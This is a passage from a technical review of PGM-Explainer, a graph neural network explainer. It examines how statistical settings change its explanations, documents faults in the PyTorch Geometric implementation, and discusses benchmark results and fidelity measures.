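A user of PGM-Explainer chooses the number of samples n, the significance threshold, the rule for when a prediction counts as changed, the perturbation probability p and the size limit M. Each choice can add nodes to the explanation or remove them, even though the model stays the same. Account B in the running example is a good test case because its effect is real but moderate. At p = 1/2, altering B raises the chance of a changed prediction from 25% to 50%.

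### Sample size and significance threshold

With average counts, B's chi-square statistic is n/15. To pass at a significance threshold of 0.05, it must exceed 3.84, which requires at least 58 samples. At 0.001, the threshold LaPLACE uses, it must exceed 10.83, which requires at least 163.

Real counts vary around their averages, so B sometimes fails with more samples than this and sometimes passes with fewer. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a relation that exists. For B, it is approximately:

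| Samples | Average χ² | p-value at the average | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 0.068 | 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.0098 | 74% | 23% |
| 200 | 13.3 | 0.00026 | 96% | 65% |
| 400 | 26.7 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | over 99% | 97% |

If two users each draw 100 samples and test at 0.05, they will disagree about B roughly 38% of the time. A stricter threshold removes false selections but also real nodes. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts an ignored account's chance of selection from one in 20 to one in 1,000, but at 100 samples it also cuts B's chance from 74% to 23%. Drawing more samples raises B's chance without raising an ignored account's, and the only drawback is the extra computing time.

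PyTorch Geometric and *pgm_explainer.py* both default to 100 samples and a threshold of 0.05, whereas Vu and Thai drew at least 400 samples for every explanation. The default replacement, a random 0 or 1, lowers B's average statistic at 100 samples from 6.7 to 2.3, so B would need 171 samples to pass at 0.05. SciPy's continuity correction also lowers B's statistic, and the effect is larger in small samples: 29% at 50 samples, compared with 8% at 200.

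### Why a small p-value need not mean a large effect

B has the same effect on the model in every row of the table above, but its p-value falls from 0.068 to less than one in a million. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence against independence, which depends on both the sample size and the size of the effect. Suppose another account raises the chance of a change only from 35.5% to 39.5%. With 4,000 samples, the most that Vu and Thai used, that account's p-value would be about 0.009. B has almost the same p-value at 100 samples, although its effect is six times as large.

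Within a single table for graph classification, the two measures mostly agree. Every node has the same number of samples and one degree of freedom, so the node with the smallest p-value also has the strongest relation to the prediction. P-values become misleading when a user compares them across explanations with different sample sizes, or reads 0.00026 as "very important". The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret and also gives the direction of the effect.

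*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from biology, involving models that predict how changing one gene affects the activity of others. Tests on their predictions found a significant effect in 67.1% of 620.9 million perturbation-gene pairs, even after correction for multiple testing. The rate was 69.2% for a baseline with no information about which gene had been perturbed. The paper suggests that this happened partly because the evaluation used repeated copies of a prediction. In the running example, pasting together four copies of a 50-sample table would likewise raise B's statistic from 3.3 to 13.3 without adding any information.

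### Testing many nodes at once

Suppose the group contains 60 accounts that the model ignores, including D. At a threshold of 0.05, an average of three of them will pass by chance, which equals the number of accounts that matter. The chance that at least one passes is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 63 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/63 = 0.0008, which keeps the chance of any false selection at or below 5%. B's statistic must now exceed 11.3, which reduces B's chance of selection at 200 samples from 96% to 62%. The chance rises to 97% with 400 samples.

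The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of the selected nodes that are false selections. To keep this rate at 5% over m tests, it works as follows:

1. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. It compares the p-value in place k with a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
3. It finds the last place where the p-value is within its limit, and selects that node and every node ranked before it.

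With 200 samples and average counts, A ranks first, and B and C tie for second with p-values of 0.00026. Both are below the limit for third place, which is 0.0024, or three times the Bonferroni threshold, so the procedure selects all three accounts. About one explanation in six would also include an account the model ignores.

Averin and colleagues warn that Benjamini–Hochberg may fail when the tests depend on one another, as they do in most causal discovery. Graph classification avoids this problem because the perturbation indicators are independent. In node classification, where the nodes' variables can be related, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is safer because it allows for any kind of dependence. With 63 tests, it divides each limit by about 4.7, and B would still pass at 200 samples.

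PyTorch Geometric applies no correction, which is common in related software. According to Averin and colleagues, users of such software treat the significance threshold as a tuning parameter rather than as a limit on errors. This is reasonable if the user knows how many nodes the explainer tested. A reader who sees only the six selected accounts cannot tell that three of them probably passed by chance.

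### Adding samples until a node passes

If B's p-value is 0.068 after 50 samples, drawing 50 more and testing again raises the rate of false selections, because an account the model ignores gets more than one chance to pass. With a threshold of 0.05 and a test after each of five equal batches, such an account passes at least once about 14% of the time.

Sequential tests avoid this by replacing the p-value with an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the two variables are independent. The user multiplies the e-values of successive samples and declares a relation once the product reaches 20. If there is no relation, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the user checks.

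A sequential test for B could work like a series of bets. If the model ignores B, then B is as likely to be altered as intact in any sample, whether or not the prediction changed. The test multiplies the running product by these factors:

| | B altered | B intact |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Prediction unchanged | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The factors in each row average 1, so the bets gain nothing on average if B is irrelevant. In the running example, B is altered in two thirds of the samples with a change and in 40% of the others, so the product grows. With average counts, it reaches 5.4 after 50 samples, 20 after 89 and about 870 after 200. An ordinary test needs 58 samples, so being able to stop at any time requires about 30 more. The factors above are the best possible for B, and a user who had to learn them from earlier samples would need even more samples.

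Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) develop such tests for black-box models in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*. They measure a model's error with the real value of a feature, then with a random substitute drawn to fit the other features. If the feature adds no information, the two errors are equal on average. One of their e-values is 1 + λ × (error with the substitute − error with the real value), where λ sets the size of the bet.

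The researchers tested several versions on HIV data, using three mutations that have no effect, a small effect and a large effect on drug resistance. Every version found a relation for the mutation with a large effect, and none did for the irrelevant one. Most versions based on differences in error also found the small effect, but a version closer to the theoretical optimum missed it. The researchers attribute that version's weakness to errors in the approximate probability model it uses.

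These methods test whether a feature is informative about a real outcome across a dataset, whereas PGM-Explainer tests whether it affects a single prediction. They also usually have to estimate how the feature depends on the others, which can cause extra false alarms. In graph classification, the explainer draws the bits in the perturbation table itself, so their distribution is known exactly and this problem doesn't arise. Sequential testing therefore seems well suited to this kind of explanation.

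### Small counts in node classification

Node classification uses 16-cell tables, which need more data than the four-cell tables above. Suppose two unrelated nodes each have a prediction that changes in 20% of samples, regardless of whether the explainer altered the node itself. With 100 samples, the expected counts are 16 in four cells, 4 in eight cells and 1 in the remaining four. Twelve of the 16 cells are therefore below the usual minimum of 5.

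A looser rule, from the statistician William Cochran, allows up to a fifth of the cells to fall below 5 if none falls below 1. These tables would need 500 samples to satisfy it. Vu and Thai used at least 800 for node classification, but the software default of 100 is far too low.

Rarer changes make the problem worse. If each prediction changes in 5% of samples, each of the four cells where both predictions change has an expected count of only 0.0625. One sample in such a cell adds 14.1 to the statistic, and the test requires 16.9. About 22% of unrelated pairs have at least one sample in these four cells.

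Tetrad lets users set a minimum count per cell. According to Tetrad, a higher minimum can improve accuracy but may reduce power in small samples. Another remedy is a permutation test, which shuffles the target's column many times and counts how often the statistic from the shuffled data is at least as large as the one from the real data. This test doesn't rely on the chi-square approximation and requires no extra runs of the model.

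### What counts as a changed prediction

The running example has so far counted every change of class. The node explainers in PyTorch Geometric and *pgm_explainer.py* instead count falls in probability of more than 0.1 by default. Under this default, a fall from 0.95 to 0.84 counts even though the class stays the same, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 does not count even if it changes the class.

To see how the threshold affects the result, suppose the model assigns these invented probabilities to "fraudulent":

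| Accounts altered | Probability | Fall | Over 0.05? | Over 0.1? | Over 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of A, B and C | 0.95 | 0 | no | no | no |
| B or C alone | 0.88 | 0.07 | yes | no | no |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| A and one of B and C | 0.30 | 0.65 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |

The class changes when the probability falls below 0.5, so this is still the model from the running example. With 100 samples and average counts, the rules lead to these results:

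| Rule | The table records a change when | χ² for A | χ² for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall over 0.05 | any of A, B and C is altered | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Fall over 0.1 | A is altered, or both B and C are | 60 | 6.7 |
| Fall over 0.2 | A is altered, and so is B or C | 60 | 6.7 |
| Largest eighth of falls | A, B and C are all altered | 13.6 | 13.6 |

At a threshold of 0.05, A and B look equally important. At 0.1 and 0.2, A looks far more important than B. The statistics are identical at these two thresholds, so the tests select the same accounts, but the fitted networks still differ. Altering A alone always counts as a change at 0.1 and never does at 0.2. Each table describes the model accurately, but raising the threshold shifts the explanation from what weakens the prediction to what overturns it.

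In node classification, both programs apply the threshold to each node's probability of belonging to the target's class. Suppose that class is "trustworthy" and the model gives a neighbour only an 8% chance of being trustworthy. That probability cannot fall by more than the threshold of 0.1, so the software never records a change for the neighbour, even if its predicted class changes. If the probability instead falls from 30% to 10%, the software records a change, although the model has only become surer that the neighbour is untrustworthy.

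For graph classification, PyTorch Geometric labels the eighth of samples with the largest falls "changed", which is 12 of 100 whatever the threshold. In the example, these are the roughly 12 samples in which the explainer alters A, B and C together. The class changes in about 37 samples, but the software labels about 25 of them "unchanged", and A's lead over B disappears.

The rule also marks samples as changed when the change is too small to be worth explaining. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.989 when the explainer alters D and 0.990 otherwise. The software would mark 12 samples as changed, all with D altered, and D would score 13.6, with a p-value of 0.0002. With a threshold of 0.1, no sample would count as changed and the explainer would select nothing.

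With 100 samples, half of which alter a node, 13.6 is also the highest statistic the node can reach under this rule. In a graph with more than about 225 nodes, even a node that fully controls the prediction would then not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The rule guarantees enough changes for the chi-square approximation to work, which may be why the software uses it. Users of the rule should check how large the marked falls are.

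### How often the explainer alters a node

The perturbation probability p affects A and B differently. These are their statistics for 100 samples, with changes of class as the outcome:

| p | Samples with a change | χ² for A | χ² for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 15.3 | 42.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 63.7 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 0.8 |

B matters only when the explainer alters A and leaves C intact. The explainer rarely alters A when p is low, and it rarely leaves C intact when p is high. A becomes easier to detect as p rises, because B or C is then almost always altered too. When p is 0.1 or 0.9, some expected counts are too small for the chi-square approximation to be reliable. As with the exclusive-or pair and the interchangeable nodes, no single p suits every case.

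The value of p also affects some of the probabilities a user reads from the fitted network. If the user specifies only that B is altered, the probability of a change equals the probability that A is altered too, which is p. The network would therefore give 50% at p = 0.5 and 30% at p = 0.3, even though the model is the same. The answer does not depend on p if the user specifies the states of A, B and C.

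### The size limit and the BIC penalty

The size limit M can remove members of the Markov blanket. Suppose the user allows two accounts besides the prediction. A always stays, while B and C have equal effects, so chance decides which of them joins it. If B does, the fitted table is:

| A altered | B altered | Probability that the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0% |
| no | yes | 0% |
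| yes | no | 50% |
| yes | yes | 100% |

The 50% looks like randomness in the model, but it comes from leaving out C.

Raising the limit to three solves this only if there are enough samples. Among 60 ignored accounts, the highest chi-square statistic has a median of 6.4, whatever the sample size. B's statistic averages 6.7 at 100 samples, so an ignored account will often take its place. At 200 samples, B's statistic averages 13.3, and B usually keeps its place.

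When a user limits the number of nodes, PyTorch Geometric returns that many nodes with the lowest p-values, whether or not they pass the significance threshold. For graph classification, it always applies a limit, by default a twentieth of the number of nodes, so the threshold doesn't affect which nodes it returns. The default limit is three for the group of 63 accounts and rounds down to zero for the original four.

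Vu and Thai report that precision for the Bitcoin-Alpha accounts fell from 87.3% with three accounts per explanation to 84.8% with five. On one artificial dataset, they first required each explanation to contain as many nodes as the known pattern, and 88.5% of the returned nodes were correct. Precision rose to 94.2% when explanations could contain fewer nodes, based on dependence tests. The same change raised precision by 1.4 percentage points on two other datasets.

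The BIC penalty can serve as a last filter. For the first arrow into the prediction, it works like a significance test with a threshold of about 0.03 at 100 samples and 0.004 at 4,000. Once A is a parent of the prediction, the threshold for adding an arrow from another account is roughly 1/n, or 0.01 at 100 samples. Most accounts that pass the pairwise tests by chance will therefore get no arrow to the prediction.

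The tests can also drop a node that BIC would have kept. With 50 samples and average counts, adding B after A would raise the log-likelihood by 5.4, more than the BIC penalty of 3.9. But B's pairwise statistic is only 3.3, so the explainer discards B before the search begins. When samples are scarce, a looser significance threshold followed by BIC may work better than a strict threshold. Neither PyTorch Geometric nor the no-child version of the algorithm offers this option.

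### Published sensitivity studies

Little published evidence shows how PGM-Explainer's settings affect its explanations. A referee of Vu and Thai's paper asked for more results under varied experimental settings, but the paper gives only one sample size per dataset. The LINDA-BN paper examines the range of perturbations, but on tabular data.

*SAM* (2020) studied other explainers and found that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to common settings, and that even a new random seed can change an explanation. This sensitivity did not show up in the average accuracy over a dataset, which papers usually report. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran GNNExplainer three times on the same model and measured the overlap between explanations as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appeared in either one. The overlap was about 0.5, as when two explanations of six edges each have four in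 common. The quality of the explanations barely changed, so several different ones seem to have been about equally good.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) is more reassuring, but its evidence is weak. It tested shifts of 0.1 in the threshold that decides which part of a graph belongs to the explanation. For one model, lowering the threshold changed accuracy by only 0.002 on two datasets but reduced it from 0.331 to 0.264 on a third. The paper found no statistically significant differences and concluded that the explanations were stable. But with ten data splits and a standard deviation of 0.121 at the original threshold, the test had little power to detect the drop on the third dataset.

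### What to report and vary

Averin and colleagues call for researchers to report their choice of test and significance threshold, and note that few of the biomedical studies they review name the test. A perturbation explanation needs a longer list:

- the number of samples, p, the replacement values and the random seed
- the rule for a changed prediction, and how many samples met it
- the number of nodes tested, the significance threshold and any correction for multiple testing
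- M, and how many nodes passed the tests before the cut

It should also give the size of each effect with a margin of error. At 200 samples, B's effect is 25 percentage points, plus or minus 13.

If the explainer saves the predicted probabilities instead of only the bits, a user can try several prediction-change thresholds, significance thresholds and size limits without running the model again. New seeds require new runs, but they show how often each node is selected. Reporting that B appeared in 15 of 20 runs is more informative than giving a single list of nodes. Changing p or the replacement values also requires new runs. At 200 samples, B's test statistic would average 14.3 at p = 0.3, 13.3 at p = 0.5 and 8.0 at p = 0.7, so B would typically pass at a significance threshold of 0.05 in all three cases, but at 0.001 only in the first two.

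## What does the available software compute?

The version of PGM-Explainer in PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0 alters nodes at random, runs chi-square tests, and returns a p-value for every node and a mask of ones and zeros that marks the selected nodes. It does not fit a Bayesian network. Every test is pairwise, because the program gives the test function an empty list of variables to hold fixed.

The original program may not have fitted a network for graph classification either. According to a comment in the library's code, the program created an object for the PC algorithm, which learns networks from independence tests, but the object "does nothing", so the library omits it. In pgmpy, the Python library that supplies the chi-square test, such an object starts learning only when the program calls another function.

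Without a network, the user loses the table that shows how nodes combine. For example, SHAP gives the same values for the "both" and "either" models. With 100 samples, average counts and p = 1/2, the p-values are also identical, because every part scores 33.3 in each model.

The program also differs from the paper in several other ways:

| | Vu and Thai | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Altered features become | the mean over all nodes | random 0s and 1s |
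| Samples per explanation | 400 to 4,000 | 100 for a node, 200 for a graph |
| Tests when explaining a node | each node against the target, then against the nodes related to it | each node against the target |
| Selection when explaining a graph | one round | two rounds |
| Result | a Bayesian network | a mask and p-values |

Vu and Thai write that they replaced features with the mean, but in five of their six artificial datasets all nodes have identical features. Mean replacement would leave the graph unchanged, as it does for the four accounts, and the explainer could not find any relevant nodes. Since the published explanations for these datasets were mostly correct, the experiments probably used a different replacement. Random 0s and 1s are the obvious candidate, because both PyTorch Geometric and *pgm_explainer.py* use them by default.

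### Explaining the class of a node

For node classification, the program works as follows:

1. It collects the nodes in the target's L-hop neighbourhood.
2. It runs the model on the original graph and on 100 altered copies.
3. It records each node's two bits as one of the four codes.
4. It tests each node's column against the target's column.
5. It selects the nodes with a p-value below 0.05. If the user has set a size limit, it instead selects that many nodes with the smallest p-values.

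Suppose the target is one of the 3,783 Bitcoin accounts, and 39 others lie within three edges of it. The program runs the model 101 times and tests each of those 39 accounts. It then returns a p-value for every account. The target, which it doesn't test, gets 0, the 39 tested accounts get their test results, and the 3,743 accounts out of range each get 1. The mask has a column for each feature, but the program always fills a selected account's whole row, so the mask doesn't show which of the account's features mattered.

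The program tests nodes only against the target, so it finds S(t) but never builds the larger set U(t). As a result, it can miss part of the Markov blanket when the target has children.

Setting a size limit can also make the program crash. To suit the test function, the program renames the first two columns of its table from 0 and 1 to "A" and "B". When there is a limit, it later looks up the selected nodes by their original column numbers, so it should crash whenever one of the first two nodes in the neighbourhood is selected. If the neighbourhood has ten nodes, the limit is three and every node is equally likely to be selected, this happens 53% of the time. The problem doesn't arise with the default setting, which has no limit.

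### Explaining the class of a graph

For graph classification, the program builds two perturbation tables. In the first round, it alters all nodes at random and uses tests to choose a few candidates. In the second, it alters only the candidates, tests again, and selects the nodes with the smallest p-values.

Round one uses the wrong column. Suppose the graph has 63 accounts, numbered 0 to 62. Columns 0 to 62 of the table record which accounts the program altered, and column 63 records the change in the prediction. The program should test each account against column 63, but it uses the number of the predicted class as the column number. If "fraudulent" is class 1, it tests every account against account 1.

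The columns for the accounts are independent random bits, so these tests can only pick up coincidences, except when the program compares account 1 with itself. That comparison gives a tiny p-value, so account 1 always becomes a candidate. With 63 accounts, the program keeps at most three candidates by default, and the other two are in effect drawn at random.

The model's responses to the altered graphs do not affect which accounts become candidates. Suppose the accounts the model uses, A, B and C, are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The candidates then always include B, but they include A only about 3% of the time and all three only once in 1,891 runs. If the model had predicted class 0, the candidates would always include A instead of B.

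Round two tests against the correct column, but it cannot fix the selection of candidates. It leaves an account that was not a candidate unperturbed in every sample, so that account gets a p-value of 1, the highest possible. Such an account can enter the final selection only by tying with a candidate that shows no relation to the prediction at all.

According to another comment in the code, the original program kept four times as many candidates as the number of nodes it was meant to return, so round two could have narrowed 12 accounts down to three. The library keeps only three because its developers thought this "more correct", which leaves almost nothing to decide in round two.

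The consequences are clearest in graphs with 20 to 39 nodes. The default limit is then one, so the explanation normally consists of only the node whose number happens to match that of the predicted class.

In graphs with fewer than 20 nodes, the limit is zero. Round two then has no candidates, so it alters nothing, and the program returns an empty mask with a p-value of 1 for every node. A user might conclude that no part of the graph matters to the prediction. Many molecules are this small. Aspirin, for example, has 13 non-hydrogen atoms.

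The program also saves the limit from the first graph with 20 or more nodes and applies it to every later graph that the same explainer object handles. If the first graph has 63 nodes, a later one with 400 gets a limit of three instead of 20. If the 400-node graph comes first, a later graph with 15 nodes causes an error because the program tries to select more candidates than the graph has nodes. An explanation can therefore depend on the order in which the user processes the graphs in a dataset.

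Two smaller faults also affect graphs. In round two, the program lists the nodes that pass the significance threshold but never uses the list, so the threshold doesn't affect the mask. In round one, the program leaves out any additional model inputs, such as edge weights, so a model that requires them will fail. If they are optional, the model will run without them. This makes no difference now because round one doesn't use the predictions, but it would matter once someone corrected the column.

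Changing one line corrects the column. A user who doesn't want to edit the library can instead set the limit to one less than the number of nodes, ignore the mask and read the p-values from round two. Each run will still leave out one node, more or less at random, so the user should repeat the run a few times. This workaround also avoids the zero limit in small graphs.

### Options that do something else

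PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.contrib*, the documentation for the part of the library that holds the explainer, describes several options that the code handles differently:

- **Choosing features.** A user can name the features to alter, but the default replacement ignores this choice and overwrites all of them.
- **Positive values only.** The documentation describes this option as a restriction on the altered features. In the code, it instead takes the absolute value of the change in a graph's predicted probability, so a rise of 0.2 counts as much as a fall of 0.2. It has no effect in node classification.
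- **Scaling.** This option should normalise the range of the altered features. The code multiplies each one by a random number between 0 and 2.
- **Random noise.** The mode that adds a little noise to each feature should always stop with an error, because the code passes the wrong kind of object to the function that limits the result.

The first of these matters most for the Bitcoin accounts. A user who wants to know whether an account's average rating affected a label might select only that feature but would get p-values for altering the vote count too.

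### How long the faults have been there

The wrong column, the zero limit and the unused list were all present in PyTorch Geometric 2.3.0, from March 2023, and the explainer's code hardly changed between that release and 2.7.0. The project's changelog, kept until May 2024, lists the explainer's addition but no later correction. The explainer is also absent from the June 2026 notes for release 2.8.

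By October 2026 PyTorch Geometric had reached version 2.8.1. To check an installation, a user can look at the first call to the chi-square function in the graph code. Its second argument should be the number of nodes, which is the position of the prediction column. If the argument is the target class instead, the installation still has the fault.

PyTorch Geometric's developers describe this part of the library as a staging area for experimental code and do not guarantee that it is stable. But a crash is easier to notice than a normal-looking mask that has little to do with the model.

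### Two other versions

*pgm_explainer.py* handles only node classification and also stops after the tests. It returns a p-value for each node in the neighbourhood, and the user must select which nodes to keep. Its explain function accepts a significance threshold and a maximum number of nodes but uses neither. Users also can't run the code that multiplies features by a random factor, because the explain function never passes on their choice of mode.

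This script and PyTorch Geometric call the same chi-square function from pgmpy, but the script expects two results from it and PyTorch Geometric expects three. They were evidently written for different versions of pgmpy, so comparing them may require two separate installations.

aimclub's *class Explain* documents an explainer that does return a fitted Bayesian network, as a pgmpy model, with the no-child constraint on by default. A second function computes the probability of the target node given a list of its neighbours, the kind of query that Vu and Thai illustrate with nodes E and A.

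However, aimclub sets the default number of samples to 20. Account B's average chi-square statistic would then be 1.3, about a third of the value needed to pass at 0.05. The probability tables would also be mostly empty, since 20 samples can fill at most 20 of the 64 rows that a node with three parents needs. To get a usable network, users would need to raise the number of samples to at least the 800 that Vu and Thai used for nodes.

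### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark that runs PGM-Explainer through PyTorch Geometric or *pgm_explainer.py* scores either a ranking of nodes by p-value or its top nodes. The paper's own experiments also scored only the selected nodes, which a referee objected to. Even for the handwritten digits, Vu and Thai asked ten people to rate the highlighted regions, not a Bayesian network. A high score in any of these tests is therefore evidence only about the selection step.

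Part of a score may also come from the target itself. For node classification, PyTorch Geometric automatically gives the target a p-value of 0, so it always ranks first. If the correct answer is a five-node pattern that includes the target, the program gets one of the five nodes right without testing it.

Some benchmarks define the correct explanation as a set of edges. PyTorch Geometric's explainer cannot output edges, so researchers must convert the nodes it selects into edges, for example by keeping each edge that joins two selected nodes. A different conversion rule could change the score even if the selected nodes stay the same.

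Graph classification scores need the most caution. If a study used one of the affected releases and took the mask as the explanation, its score for PGM-Explainer is close to that of randomly chosen nodes. A low score would then reflect the software rather than the method. Before relying on such a comparison, a reader needs to know which program the researchers ran, whether they used the mask or the p-values, and what size limit they set.

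## How well have these explanations done in experiments?

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on artificial graphs, Bitcoin accounts and handwritten digits, and it beat the other explainers on all three. Later comparisons used other measures and had more mixed results. All of these experiments score the nodes that the method selects, not the Bayesian network.

### Patterns planted in artificial graphs

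The six artificial datasets follow a design by Ying and colleagues. Each dataset attaches many copies of a small pattern, such as a five-node house, to a large base graph. A graph neural network learns to classify nodes by their role. If the target node belongs to a pattern of k nodes, each explainer returns the k nodes it ranks highest. The explainer's accuracy is the share of these nodes that belong to the pattern.

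Vu and Thai compared PGM-Explainer with their own extension of SHAP to graphs and with GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for every edge. They gave two figures for GNNExplainer where they could, one from Ying and colleagues' paper and one from their own run with the default settings:

| Dataset | Planted pattern | PGM-Explainer | SHAP | GNNExplainer, published | GNNExplainer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
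| Syn 1 | house | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.729 |
| Syn 2 | house, in two joined graphs | 0.926 | 0.741 | 0.836 | 0.750 |
| Syn 3 | grid | 0.885 | 0.872 | – | 0.741 |
| Syn 4 | cycle | 0.954 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.862 |
| Syn 5 | grid | 0.878 | 0.641 | 0.875 | 0.842 |
| Syn 6 | bottle | 0.953 | 0.741 | – | 0.612 |

PGM-Explainer has the highest accuracy in every row, but on four of the six datasets it leads the next-best figure by less than two percentage points. GNNExplainer's accuracy on Syn 1 differs by almost 20 points between the two runs. Vu and Thai suggest that they did not have the settings used for the published figures. Differences in settings can therefore matter more than most of the differences between methods in this table.

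The clearest result is for Syn 6, which Vu and Thai designed to test joint effects. It contains the five-node pattern from their example, in which A, B and C jointly determine E's role. On average, PGM-Explainer found 4.8 of the five correct nodes, SHAP found 3.7 and GNNExplainer found 3.1. PGM-Explainer selects nodes with pairwise tests, so the nodes it found must have had some pairwise relation to the target, unlike the exclusive-or pair. The result doesn't show whether the fitted tables described the joint effect correctly.

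### Bitcoin accounts

For the Bitcoin accounts, nobody knows which neighbours the model relies on, so Vu and Thai used a substitute for the correct explanation. They counted an account in an explanation as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. Precision is the share of accounts that were not wrong:

| Explainer | Bitcoin-Alpha, 3 accounts | Bitcoin-Alpha, 5 accounts | Bitcoin-OTC, 3 accounts | Bitcoin-OTC, 5 accounts |
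|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-Explainer | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| SHAP | 0.537 | 0.465 | 0.607 | 0.566 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.307 | 0.385 | 0.312 |

The gaps are large, but the measure is weak. A program that listed three accounts with positive ratings of the target would score 100% without running the model. Accounts two or three edges away count as wrong if they did not rate the target themselves, although a three-layer model can use their features. Members who rated the target negatively also count as wrong, even when the model labels the target "not trustworthy" and they would be a natural part of the explanation. The table shows that PGM-Explainer mostly picks accounts that rated the target positively, but it is much weaker evidence that the model relies on those accounts.

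### Digits rated by people

For the handwritten digits, Vu and Thai randomly picked 48 graphs that the model had classified correctly. Ten people rated, from 0 to 10, how important they thought each explainer's highlighted regions were to the model's prediction. PGM-Explainer chose two to four regions per digit, 3.08 on average, while SHAP and a simple gradient method always chose three. Vu and Thai left out GNNExplainer because the digit model could not process its fractional edge weights.

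PGM-Explainer's explanations received much higher scores than the others. However, the raters saw only the digit and the highlighted regions, so they had to guess what the model used. Their scores measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model does. If a model recognised a 7 by the empty space in the lower right corner, an explainer that highlighted that corner would be faithful, but people would probably give it a low score. The study used only correct predictions, which makes such differences harder to notice because a model is more likely to have used sensible evidence when it was right.

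One referee of Vu and Thai's paper asked for more explanation of the digit results, including results for different numbers of selected nodes. Another objected, as mentioned earlier, that there was "no verification of the induced dependencies".

### Is the planted pattern the right answer?

The artificial datasets may not avoid the problem with human ratings. The researchers know which pattern determines each node's label because they assigned the labels, but the trained network may predict them in another way.

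Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), which tested PGM-Explainer and four other explainers. If a network needs only part of a pattern, or is too inaccurate to have learned it, an explainer that correctly reports what the network does will score lower. They proposed three new benchmarks that give the network less freedom in what evidence it uses. In one of them, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so a network that predicts the label well should need the path between the two.

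Vu and Thai's results show signs of both problems. They noticed that the networks could sometimes determine a node's role without the whole pattern, which is why precision rose when they let PGM-Explainer return fewer nodes. Suppose a network needs only the three nodes of a house's triangle. A faithful explainer that must return five nodes has to add two that don't matter, and its accuracy depends on whether those two happen to be in the house. The network for Syn 2 was only 85.4% accurate, but the scoring treats the pattern as the correct explanation even for nodes the network misclassified.

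Another problem is that an explainer can find the planted pattern without learning anything about the network. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve explainers, including PGM-Explainer, on artificial datasets made with Vu and Thai's code. The most accurate was personalised PageRank, which never runs the network. It ranks parts of the graph by how often a random walk visits them. The walk starts at the target, follows edges at random and regularly jumps back to the start. The method works here because the planted pattern surrounds the target.

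PGM-Explainer may also benefit from favouring nodes close to the target. In node classification, it can select a neighbour simply because changing the target's features changes the neighbour's prediction, which is most likely for nearby nodes. Vu and Thai included no distance-based baseline, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures how much of the score comes from closeness to the target.

There is also a reason to keep testing explanations against a known correct answer. The main alternative, fidelity, measures how the model's prediction changes when part of the input is removed. *QGShap* (2025) warns that fidelity can stay high even when an explainer gives its highest score to the wrong nodes, so it also reports the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes shared by the explanation and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either.

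The running example shows what each measure misses. The model uses exactly A, B and C, and removing an account means setting its flag to 0:

| Explanation | Prediction survives with only these accounts | Prediction changes without them | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 0.33 |
| B, C | yes | no | 0.67 |
| A, B | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes | 0.75 |

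The last three explanations pass both fidelity tests, although one omits C and another includes D, which the model doesn't use. The Jaccard index gives them different scores, but it scores an explanation listing B and C the same as one listing A and B, even though removing B and C leaves the prediction unchanged.

The Jaccard index is trustworthy here because we know the model's rule, not just how someone labelled the data. Researchers could also know a network's rule by writing it in by hand instead of training the network. This would settle the dispute over correct answers, but the results might not carry over to trained networks.

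### Removing the explanation and rerunning the model

Amara and colleagues prefer fidelity because it needs no planted answer and works on real data. They use two scores:

- **Fidelity+** is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed. A high score means that the explanations are necessary.
- **Fidelity−** is the share of predictions that change when only the explanation is kept. A low score means that the explanations are sufficient.

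Their characterization score is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−:

characterization = 2 × fid₊ × (1 − fid₋) / (fid₊ + 1 − fid₋)

It is high only if both parts are high. An explainer whose explanations are always sufficient but never necessary scores 0.

Amara and colleagues ran the twelve explainers on ten real datasets of web pages, research papers, actors and Facebook pages. They explained 100 predictions per dataset, repeated each experiment with five random seeds and used explanations of ten edges for the main comparison. They tested four settings, varying whether the explanation had to account for the true label or the model's prediction and whether its edges had weights.

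Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input, had the best overall characterization score. Most explainers found sufficient explanations, but only Saliency, Occlusion and a distance-based baseline reached a fidelity+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings. PGM-Explainer's fidelity+ was therefore at most 0.6 in every setting, so its characterization score could not have exceeded 0.75 even if its explanations had always been sufficient.

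This looks much worse than the results from 2020, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

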